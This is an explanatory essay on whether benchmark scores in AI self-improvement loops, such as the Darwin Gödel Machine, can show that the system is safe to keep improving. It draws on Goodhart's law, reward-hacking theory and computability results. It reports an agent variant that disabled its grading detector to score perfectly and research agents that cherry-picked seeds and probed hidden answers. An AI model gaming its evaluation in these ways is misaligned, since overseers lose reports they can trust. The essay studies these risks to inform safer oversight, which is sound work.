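# Benchmark Scores as Evidence That a Self-Improving AI System Is Safe to Improve

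## How benchmark scores came to decide which self-improvements are kept

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. In SWE-bench, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, a system receives the code of a real software project and a report of a problem in it. Tests then check whether the system's changes solved the problem, and the score is the percentage of problems solved. Such a score is a proxy, a quantity that people measure because they cannot directly measure the one they care about, which in this case is programming ability.

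People usually read a benchmark score after a system is finished, but a self-improvement loop uses the score while the system is still changing. In each round, an AI system proposes changes to itself, a program tests them, and the next round starts from a system that includes the changes that were kept. Having a person judge every change would be slow, so the builders of these loops mostly use a benchmark score to decide which ones to keep. When the score rises, it is easy to conclude that the system has become better at its work, and then that it is still safe to run and improve further, but the benchmark directly measures only the rise in the score.

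### What the loop changes and what it tests

A language model by itself only produces text. To open files, run commands and work on a task for an hour, it needs a harness, meaning the code, prompts and tools that turn it into an agent. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as the model's numerical parameters plus the harness, for which they prefer the older word "scaffold". They define self-improvement as a lasting change to either part that the agent brings about through its own activity. Changing the parameters means training, which is slow and expensive. The harness is ordinary software, so changes to it are quick to make and easy to undo, and many self-improvement loops in the recent literature change only the harness. Some now change both. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a loop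 that alternates between revising the harness and training the model. This loop raised the average share of solved tasks on three coding benchmarks from 57.8% to 64.8%.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the loop into four stages. First, the agent works through a set of practice tasks. Second, the agent or another model searches the records for recurring failures. Third, one of them writes a change to the harness, producing a modified version of the agent called a variant. Fourth, an automatic procedure called the acceptance test decides whether to keep the variant. A variant that passes goes into use or storage. Some loops have a single incumbent, the version currently in use, and a variant must beat it to replace it. Others store a population of earlier variants, called an archive, and pick parents for new variants from it. A variant's lineage is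 the chain of versions leading to it from the first agent.

*karpathy/autoresearch*, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has about the simplest acceptance test there can be. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, lets the training run for five minutes and looks at one number, the trained model's prediction error on validation text. If the number improved, the change stays. Otherwise the agent reverts it. About a hundred such experiments fit into one night. (The agent here works on another model and not on itself, so this is a cousin of a self-improvement loop, but the test has the same form.)

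### The Gödel machine: no change without a proof

The idea of a self-improving machine is much older than language models, and so is the difficulty of deciding which changes to keep. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that would design better machines, but he did not give a method. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But as Ren and colleagues recount, its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the changes by reading the output and removing unproductive rules.

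In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed replacing the person with a mathematical proof. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world as well as it can, and it need not be very good. The other searches for proofs. For the search to get anywhere, the programmer must supply axioms, which are statements the machine may take as true. They describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what the initial software is, how the environment may react to the machine's outputs, and what each action costs. They also define a utility function, a formula for what the machine is supposed to achieve. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment *t* to the end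 of the machine's life *T*:

utility = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The proof searcher then looks for a candidate rewrite and a proof that carrying it out now yields higher utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search. Schmidhuber calls the statement to be proved the target theorem. Once the searcher finds both, the rewrite runs and may replace all of the software, including the proof searcher.

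The alternative in that comparison, "continue to search", includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that gives a quick gain but blocks a larger one would fail the test. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The utility of a change also includes the effects of everything that follows from it, such as a destructive second change made possible by a harmless first one. The machine can therefore accept a change only with a proof that it is good for all the later self-modifications it affects.

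This guarantee is very strong, but it covers only utility as the programmer defined it. Schmidhuber points out that if reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because running that software only slows it down. A proof that a change raises utility would therefore prove the change safe only if the utility function rules out the harms in question and the axioms describe the world correctly.

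Nobody has been able to run a modern AI system this way. One reason is that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, as Kurt Gödel showed, so the machine may have to pass over some good changes. A machine with limited time must also pass over changes whose proofs take too long to find. A more ordinary obstacle is writing the axioms. An engineer can write down exactly how a processor updates a register, but no one can do the same for how a large language model will behave after a change to its prompt. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the evidence on learning systems in general comes from noisy trials and does not add up to a formal proof of improvement.

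### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a test in place of the proof

The best-known working descendant of the Gödel machine does not require proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that without restrictive assumptions, no one can prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new tool for running tests may suit a coding agent in one setup but confuse an agent that works in another. So they let the agent make the change and then measure what happens. The "Darwin" in the name refers to natural selection, which also tries variations out instead of verifying them in advance. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

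The system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Only the Python code around the model changes. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only replace whole files. In the SWE-bench experiments, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from 2024, both to modify their own code and to attempt the test tasks.

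Each round begins with a weighted random choice of a parent from the archive. The weight given to each agent depends on its benchmark score α, a fraction between 0 and 1, and on the number *n* of its children that still work as code editors.

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The left-hand factor gives more weight to agents with high scores, and the right-hand factor gives more weight to agents with few working children. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children yet has a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% and also has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the stronger agent is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. Every agent with a score below 100% keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

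Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed, along with the benchmark's tests for that task, and writes a request for one general improvement, as if to a programmer. The parent then modifies its own code to carry out the request, which produces a new variant. Because o1 sees the tests, it could put the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues instructed it to avoid changes specific to one project, and they found no sign of memorised answers when they checked the logs and modifications by hand.

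The variant takes the benchmark in stages because testing is the expensive part (60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350). It first gets 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 and ranks among the best two in the archive, it gets another 140, for a total of 200. The researchers chose the 40% threshold as a rule of thumb after seeing how much scores fluctuated in early runs.

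A variant enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. Of the variants on SWE-bench, 51.3% met that condition. The score affects how likely a variant is to have descendants, so poor variants stay in the archive but mostly have none. It also determines which variants get a more careful test and which agent the researchers finally present as the best.

The lenient rule keeps variants that score lower than their parents because they can still lead to better ones. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such variants, at iterations 4 and 56. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the highest scorer as the parent, the final SWE-bench result was 39.7% instead of 50.0%. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest working version, it was 23.0%, barely above the starting score. Later designs often have stricter admission rules. Shah and Kathrotia,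 for instance, would admit a change only if its new code runs and the agent does no worse on a separate set of validation tasks.

Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best independently verified open-source agent designed by people at the time solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks using the same model. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide selection, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, while the winner did better on the tasks used to select it, although with only 50 tasks, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

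The changes are ones a sensible engineer might make. The agents enabled their editor to view a range of lines and to replace a single passage. They added a check that rejects solutions that are empty or edit only test files, and then tries again. They also began to produce several solutions and have a model pick the best. The gains carried over, to varying degrees, to other models and to the benchmark that was not used to guide the search.

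### From a higher score to a safe system

Anyone who lets such a loop run because its scores are rising is inferring that a higher score means a better coder, that a better coder is better at modifying itself, and that the resulting agent is safe to keep and to use as the starting point for more changes. Any one of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right.

Zhang and colleagues call it "a key assumption" that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding, and hence a better ability to self-modify. Elsewhere they state the link more firmly. So does Sakana AI, the company that developed the system with them, which writes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that better performance on coding challenges "means it has also gotten better at improving itself".

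A benchmark score is plausible evidence of coding skill as long as the tasks resemble real work and the agent solves them honestly. But an agent may cheat, as one variant did in a side experiment when it earned a perfect score by disabling the detector that was supposed to grade it.

There is a good argument that a better coding agent should also be better at modifying itself, because the agent is a piece of code and changing it is a coding task. There is also some evidence. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never worked on their successors. Progress tapered off early, and the run ended at 39.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system. A smaller share of variants worked, 32.5% compared with 51.3%, but self-modification alone can hardly explain that difference, because the share was also 32.5% in a version that modified itself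 but had no archive.

Other researchers have found only a loose link between coding and self-modification. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report a mismatch between an agent's coding score and its potential for further self-improvement. Their system therefore uses estimates based on agents' descendants to choose which agents to expand, according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code review its own finished sessions and propose changes to its harness. They then tested twelve of the changes on later tasks from the same projects. For seven of them, the problem the change was meant to prevent occurred in sessions without the change. The change eliminated the problem in two of these cases, reduced it in one and made no difference in four. Some changes created extra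 work on unrelated tasks. The study was small and did not involve selection over many rounds, so it does not contradict the Darwin Gödel Machine's results, but it does suggest that an agent can be good at fixing other people's software and still be mediocre at judging what is wrong with itself.

Inferring safety from a benchmark score is a different kind of inference. A system is safe to improve if its present version causes no unacceptable harm and further rounds of improvement will preserve that. The second condition concerns versions that do not exist yet. A variant could behave impeccably and still have removed a log or a check that would have restrained its descendants. A proof in Schmidhuber's sense accounts for those later versions, at least for whatever the utility function covers, while a benchmark run measures one version on one set of tasks.

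Zhang and colleagues warn that changes that serve only the benchmark might introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour, and that where a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". They do not claim that a rising score shows safety, and their ethics statement calls benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient indicators of general AI development". They give other grounds for considering their experiments safe. The agents ran with time limits and restricted network access in sandboxes, closed-off environments from which they could not alter the host computer. The researchers monitored the changes, kept every lineage in the archive for review, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

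These precautions all sit outside the selection process. Within it, no human judges a variant, and neither the entry condition nor the weight formula has a term for safety. If two variants solve equally many tasks but one uses riskier means, the procedure treats them alike. An operator who removes the sandbox and the reviewers but changes nothing else is therefore inferring safety from the score, even without saying so. One remedy is to add a separate safety requirement to the acceptance test. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, sketches a rule that requires a variant to improve on held-out tasks by a set margin and also meet a safety threshold. Yang has not built the system, and the proposal does not provide a trustworthy measure of safety, which is the hard part.

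People read a high capability score as a sign that a change was good, but they also read a low score as a sign that the system is harmless. According to this inability argument, a system that tests show is too weak to do the harm in question is safe whatever its tendencies. AI developers use versions of the argument in their safety frameworks, and it also appears in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Zhang and colleagues write that their work stays within safe bounds partly because of "the current limitations of frontier FMs" (the best foundation models of the day), and they concede that scaled-up versions of the system could be unsafe.

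The inability argument can be sound for a one-off test of a finished system. It fits poorly with a self-improvement loop that selects for high scores, because each success removes some of the weakness that was supposed to make the system safe. The judgment about current limitations also applied to models from 2024 and early 2025, and it stops holding as models improve. Even at the outset, the low score understated what the system could do. The SWE-bench agent used the same language model when it scored 20% as when it scored 50%, so the model was already capable of the higher score with a better harness, which the loop was meant to provide.

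## How selecting for a score weakens its link to safety

A benchmark score can be a fair guide to a group of agents until someone uses it to choose among them. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, warning that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once policymakers try to steer by it. Goodhart's law now means, more broadly, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people use it as a target. A self-improvement loop selects heavily on its benchmark score, because it tests many variants, favours the high scorers and builds new variants from them.

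### Four ways the link can break

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which selecting for a metric can weaken its link to a goal. They imagine a regulator who cares about the goal but can observe only the metric, and who keeps whatever scores above some threshold. An acceptance test with a minimum score selects systems in the same way.

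Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus a random error, a variant with a very high score probably has both real skill and good luck. Suppose 80 variants are equally good, and each would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. If each attempts 60 tasks, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the best variant will score around 55%. Reusing the same tasks in every round adds further error. Agents can also select for lucky results themselves. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes research agents that privately ran a method many times with different random seeds and shared only the best result. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional Goodhart seems the easiest form to beat, since ordinary statistics can estimate how far to discount a high score.

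Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which anyone observed the link between score and safety. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads wind speeds too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. In agents, persistence might follow the same pattern. Ordinary variants that try again after a failed command solve more tasks and cause no trouble, so selection favours persistence. Eventually a variant tries to get around a refused permission as if it were another failed command, which nothing in the earlier variants' behaviour would have shown.

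Causal Goodhart occurs when a change raises the metric without advancing the goal. A careful engineer may build agents that score well and keep good logs, because the engineer's care produces both. If a loop then raises the score by adding a retry step, there is no reason to expect better logs, because the loop has added no care. So a correlation across agents that people designed may not hold across a loop's variants of one agent.

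Adversarial Goodhart involves a second actor whose goals differ from the regulator's. The incentive can create those goals, as in the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. Akhbari describes agents that submitted both possible answers to a hidden question, compared the scores and so learned which was right. The variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that disabled its own detector is a similar case.

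All four mechanisms can weaken the link between a score and coding skill, but a coding benchmark at least measures something close to that skill. Most capability benchmarks do not measure safety at all, so whether selecting for high scores helps or harms safety depends on how scores and safety happen to be correlated.

### The best of 80 variants

Suppose a loop tests 80 variants, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine had iterations, and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose also that each variant has a level of safety that someone could in principle measure, such as how rarely it takes unauthorised actions. Express both quantities in standard deviations from the average variant, and let them be jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and a correlation *r* links them. The expected safety of a variant with score *s* is then

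expected safety = r × s

The highest of 80 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the average maximum of N draws cannot exceed √(2 ln N), which is 2.96 for 80 draws. The average maximum grows slowly with N, and 800 variants would raise it only to about 3.2. Multiplying 2.43 by *r* gives the expected safety of the winner.

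| Correlation between score and safety | Expected safety of the winner | Chance that the winner is less safe than the average variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.73 | 22% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | −0.49 | 69% |

In the top row, selecting for the score improves safety, but far less than selecting for safety directly, which would yield +2.43. With no correlation, selecting for the score does no more for safety than picking a variant at random. A negative correlation is plausible wherever precautions take extra time or steps, as when an agent stops to ask for permission. In that case, searching more variants increases the expected loss of safety, from 0.49 to about 0.64 with 800 variants.

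The scores look the same in all three cases, so an operator who sees only that the best variant scored 2.4 standard deviations above the mean cannot tell which case applies.

### A rare shortcut, and what happens when children inherit it

The bell-curve model is a mild case because it assumes that the relation between score and safety is linear and the same at every score. Real populations can contain a few variants that differ in kind from the rest. Suppose 5% of variants use an unsafe shortcut, such as opening a file of answers they have no permission to read, and that it adds 2 standard deviations to their score. The other 95% have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. What share of the variants scoring above 2.5 use the shortcut?

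A variant without the shortcut exceeds 2.5 with probability 0.0062. A variant with it needs only 0.5 from its other qualities, which happens with probability 0.3085. Therefore

share with shortcut = (0.05 × 0.3085) / (0.05 × 0.3085 + 0.95 × 0.0062) ≈ 0.72

Out of 10,000 variants, about 154 with the shortcut and 59 without it would pass the threshold. Variants with the shortcut would make up 22% of those that pass at a threshold of 1 and 94% at a threshold of 3.5, so stricter selection makes the flaw more common among the variants that pass. In a population of 80, only about four variants would carry the shortcut, but one of them would have the top score about 70% of the time. A reviewer who examined ten variants at random would have a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

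If selection is repeated and the winners become parents, their children inherit any shortcut in the code but not luck, so the scores of a merely lucky variant's children fall back. In the example above, selecting at a threshold of 2.5 multiplies the odds that a variant carries the shortcut by about 50 (0.3085 / 0.0062). If every child inherits the shortcut and the other influences on its score start afresh, the share of variants with the shortcut rises from 5% to 72% after one round and to 99% after two. With a threshold of 1, the share rises more slowly, to 22%, 60%, 89% and 98% after one to four rounds.

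Gradual changes compound in the same way. Suppose each round tests 80 new variants, the highest scorer becomes the only parent, and its children's safety varies around its own with the same spread as before. If the correlation between score and safety is −0.2, average safety falls by about half a standard deviation per round, or nearly two standard deviations over four rounds. With a correlation of +0.3, average safety would rise for as long as the correlation lasted.

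In a real loop such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, low scorers can still become parents, so a shortcut would spread more slowly and lineages without it could survive. But Akhbari argues that in an evolutionary loop the exposure depends on the total number of candidates evaluated, so spreading the same number of evaluations over more generations would not necessarily reduce it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that improved its own prompts. One prompt change raised the share of explanations approved by an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects, which was its job. Because the prompt was permanent, it would have applied to every later input. A person can read a prompt change, unlike a change to a model's parameters, but Wahi points out that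 its effects can still be hard to foresee.

### Can any proxy be safe to optimise?

One response to these examples is to look for a proxy that cannot be gamed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. They compare policies, which are complete rules for how an agent acts. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies A and B such that

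proxy(A) < proxy(B) and goal(A) > goal(B)

A proxy is hackable if some change raises the proxy's value but lowers the true goal's value, and unhackable if no such change exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never means a worse result for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving things out is harmless here only if everything omitted, combined, matters no more than any single thing the proxy counts. If the kitchen were worth 3 points, even the two-room proxy would fail. A benchmark that omits safety probably fails in the same way, since most people would consider a serious safety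 failure worse than one unsolved programming task.

Skalse and colleagues then prove that if an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the goal does or rank them all as equal. The core of the argument uses a weighted coin toss that picks either the best policy or the worst. Suppose some third policy is worth as much as a toss with a 60% chance of picking the best policy according to the proxy, but only as much as one with a 40% chance according to the goal. A fair coin toss is then worse than the third policy on the proxy but better on the goal, so the proxy is hackable. To rule out every such case, the proxy and the goal must rank all policies the same way.

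Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, requiring that the policies differ in more than one direction in how often they take each action in each situation.) An archive of 80 variants is a finite set, so some proxy would be safe for choosing among them. But the theorem does not show that a given benchmark is such a proxy, and each new variant changes the set.

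Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy counts as hackable even if its only conflict with the true goal involves behaviour that no search would find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs when an optimised policy does worse on the true goal than the policy it started from. For a self-improvement loop, this suggests checking whether the latest variant is at least as safe as the first agent, which still requires a way to measure safety.

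### What happens to qualities that nobody scores

An omitted quality could simply stay as it was. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that an optimised agent will instead neglect it. They adapt a model from economics in which workers neglect the parts of a job that their employer does not measure. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Each quality has a true importance *w*, and the scored ones also have a weight *r* in the evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the true goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if the qualities had these weights:

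scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

Suppose problem-solving and safety matter equally, but the evaluation covers only problem-solving. Let *w* and *r* equal 1, and let quality grow with the square root of effort. The best division of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50. At λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80 units into problem-solving and 20 into safety. At λ = 0.9, it puts only about 1 unit into safety. Wang and Huang prove more generally that the agent's division of effort differs from the ideal one, giving too little to unscored qualities and leaving the user worse off.

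They also argue that tools make the problem worse, because any two tools can interact in ways that matter. If every pair does, 10 tools give 55 qualities to check, one for each tool and one for each pair, and 20 tools give 210. Unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. This matters for agents that write new tools for themselves.

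The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It compares the agent with an ideal division of the same effort, so it does not show that safety declines over time. If improvements raised the total from 100 units to 300, the agent at λ = 0.5 would put 60 units into safety, more than the ideal agent did at the start. Wang and Huang also concede that an unscored quality can benefit from effort spent on a related scored one. They assume that the evaluation omits something, arguing that a single overall score carries too little information to cover everything. Wahi argues more convincingly that a single number can rank outcomes perfectly if it reflects everything that matters, though nobody has such a number for safety.

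Wang and Huang's theorem assumes that the evaluation is fixed, but they conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to put effort into weakening the evaluation itself.

### Why the largest errors matter most

The harm from selecting for a high score depends heavily on how large the score's errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as a proxy U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. It examines how the average V changes among cases where U exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit.

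If the true value V and the error X are independent and the error has a light tail, so that large errors become rare very quickly, the average true value keeps rising with stronger selection as long as V has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail, so that its probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to where it was before any selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the score U is 10 and V and X follow bell curves of equal width, each most likely contributed about 5, because one value of 10 would be far rarer than two of 5. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a single error of nearly 10 is more likely, so a high score is evidence only of a large error.

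A heavy tail is like the shortcut example, but with rare shortcuts of every size. A score between 0% and 100% cannot strictly have a heavy tail, but it can come close enough to have the same effect in practice. If variants that take no shortcuts average 50% with a standard deviation of 6 points, a variant that scores 100% by disabling the grader is about eight standard deviations above that average.

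El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. With normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak effect. When the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. As a rough rule for such cases, they warn against selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Picking the best of 80 means keeping the top 1.25%, which would require a correlation of about 0.9999. In other cases the harm starts only under much stronger selection, or not at all if the goal has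 the heavier tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommender and used a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was to choose among 100,000 settings. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the setting that ranked highest on it had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting. They conclude that a correlation alone "should not count as a strong argument for the safety of maximizing" a measure.

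More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer, were mostly consistent with light tails. But light tails help reliably only if the error is independent of the true value, and they think this condition fails in practice. Suppose a grader judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but is erratic about mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre answers that the grader happens to overrate, even if its errors have a light tail and average zero.

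### From the 2022 curves to safety filters

Much of this theory tries to explain an older experimental result. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and smaller reward models served as proxies. As optimisation against a proxy increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers did not expect these curves to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy, because the models of the time were too weak to do this. Models are no longer too weak, and researchers have since measured reward hacking in self-rewriting agents.

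Later work showed that the true value need not rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods such as best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Under their assumptions, the true value has at most one turning point as N grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wahi gives a simple example of a harmless proxy error, in which the proxy overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

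Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, added a safety filter that removes answers it considers unsafe before a reward model picks the best one. Yang's proposed acceptance test, which includes a safety threshold, has much the same structure. The problem is the few unsafe answers that pass the filter. In a toy example, 39% of candidates were safe and passed, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model made much larger errors when scoring the unsafe answers. With a single candidate, 2.3% of returned answers were unsafe, but with 8,192 candidates, 99.96% were. Picking at random among the answers that passed kept the rate near its starting level, so selecting for reward caused the increase.

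The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful test prompts. As the number of candidates, N, increased from 1 to 256, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model but the same filter and answers, the share fell to 6.8%. A safety filter's average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the effect of selection, which also depends on how the score ranks the filter's mistakes. The analysis covers only independent candidates. Wachi and colleagues note that steering later candidates towards high scores might amplify the errors more, but they did not test this.

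### When a score stays useful, and what a loop can check

Some proxies can still be useful. People often improve things with imperfect measures, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over to other models and to a benchmark that did not guide the search. The theory also includes several conditions under which selecting for a score can remain a good idea.

A flawed score can still be useful if selection on it stays limited. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that pursuing a flawed proxy can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, even though a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe by maximising the same proxy. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The constraint is a problem for self-improvement, because the loop is meant to make the system more capable.

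A self-improvement loop can stop after testing a fixed number of variants, but scores alone are not enough to set that number. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the point at which more selection starts to hurt, but it needs a sample of cases with known true values. *Whether or Where?* (2026) similarly proposes using a separate audit set to test whether the top-ranked answers are better and to decide how much selection to allow. Both methods assume a fixed source of candidates, whereas a self-improvement loop changes its source every round. Limiting the size of each change is not a dependable substitute because, as Wahi notes, a one-line instruction can greatly alter an agent's behaviour.

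A score can also stay useful if its errors have a light tail and do not depend on the true value. A loop cannot check these conditions directly because it records scores, not errors. It can flag suspiciously high scores for a person to inspect, which would probably catch a variant that disabled its grader. But 80 variants are too few to learn much about rare events. If a shortcut appears in one variant out of a thousand, there is a 92% chance that none of the 80 has it, and a longer run may still find it.

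The most hopeful possibility is that the score and safety share a cause. For example, an agent that understands instructions better may solve more tasks and also do less accidental damage. Selecting for the score would then improve safety too, but only while the loop raises the score by improving understanding. Checking this requires measuring the variants' safety separately and seeing whether the changes that raised the score also raised safety. Even with perfect safety measurements for 80 variants, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.09 to 0.49. That correlation would also mostly describe ordinary variants, while the loop builds on the exceptional ones.

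## What an automatic acceptance test can guarantee

Even if a benchmark measured exactly the right quality, a self-improvement loop would still need an acceptance test that can distinguish real improvements from apparent ones. Computability theory, the study of what programs can decide, limits what such tests can do, even without noise. The more practical difficulty is that a benchmark is a finite sample of tasks, and a loop that uses the same sample hundreds of times will probably accept some changes that raise the score on that sample without improving the system. Statistical methods can control this kind of error, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 adapt them to self-improving agents.

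### A variant that is good only if the test rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the incumbent and the variant as programs. The acceptance test is a third program that reads both and always stops with a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, since a test that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no test can have both properties for all possible programs.

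The proof works even with a very simple idea of quality. Suppose a program's true score is 1 if it eventually prints 1 on a certain fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent prints 0, so its score is 0. The variant does the following:

1. It runs the acceptance test on the incumbent and on its own code.
2. If the verdict is "accept", it prints 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it prints 1.

If the test accepts this variant, the variant prints 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so the test is not sound. If the test rejects it, the variant prints 1 and is a real improvement, so the test is not complete. (A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)

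Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of all other programs. For any given test, they add a concrete variant that defeats it. They also extend the result to a task that seems easier than judging every variant, which is to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. No program can do this reliably, even if it can read the code that produces the list.

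Making the test random does not get around the first theorem. Suppose the test flips coins and gives the right verdict at least two times out of three. Because it always stops, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips, so an ordinary program could try them all and return the more common verdict. That program would always be right without using randomness, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the test's code does not help in principle either, because the variant that the test misjudges exists whether or not anyone can write it. In practice, hiding the code makes an attack harder, although an agent may learn to predict a hidden test from its past verdicts.

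A self-improvement loop can guarantee that it accepts only real improvements (soundness) if it gives up on accepting all of them (completeness). The Gödel machine does this by requiring a proof for every change, and Moser and colleagues show that any test of this type must miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorems do not cover a test that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always stops with a computable answer.

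### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

Working loops give each variant a fixed amount of time and try a limited number of variants, so the test doesn't have to determine whether a program would eventually succeed. Moser and colleagues show that under these conditions a test can be both sound and complete by running every variant and comparing the results. The self-referential variant is no longer a threat, because the test may run each variant for the full time allowed and so takes longer than that as a whole. A variant that runs the test inside itself would therefore time out and score 0.

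But the guarantee now applies to the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this score rises every round while the true score, which has no time limit, falls. Suppose the first version solves all ten tasks but takes slightly too long on each. Every update then makes the system fast enough on one task for it to count, but makes it fail another that it was still solving too slowly.

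| Round | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
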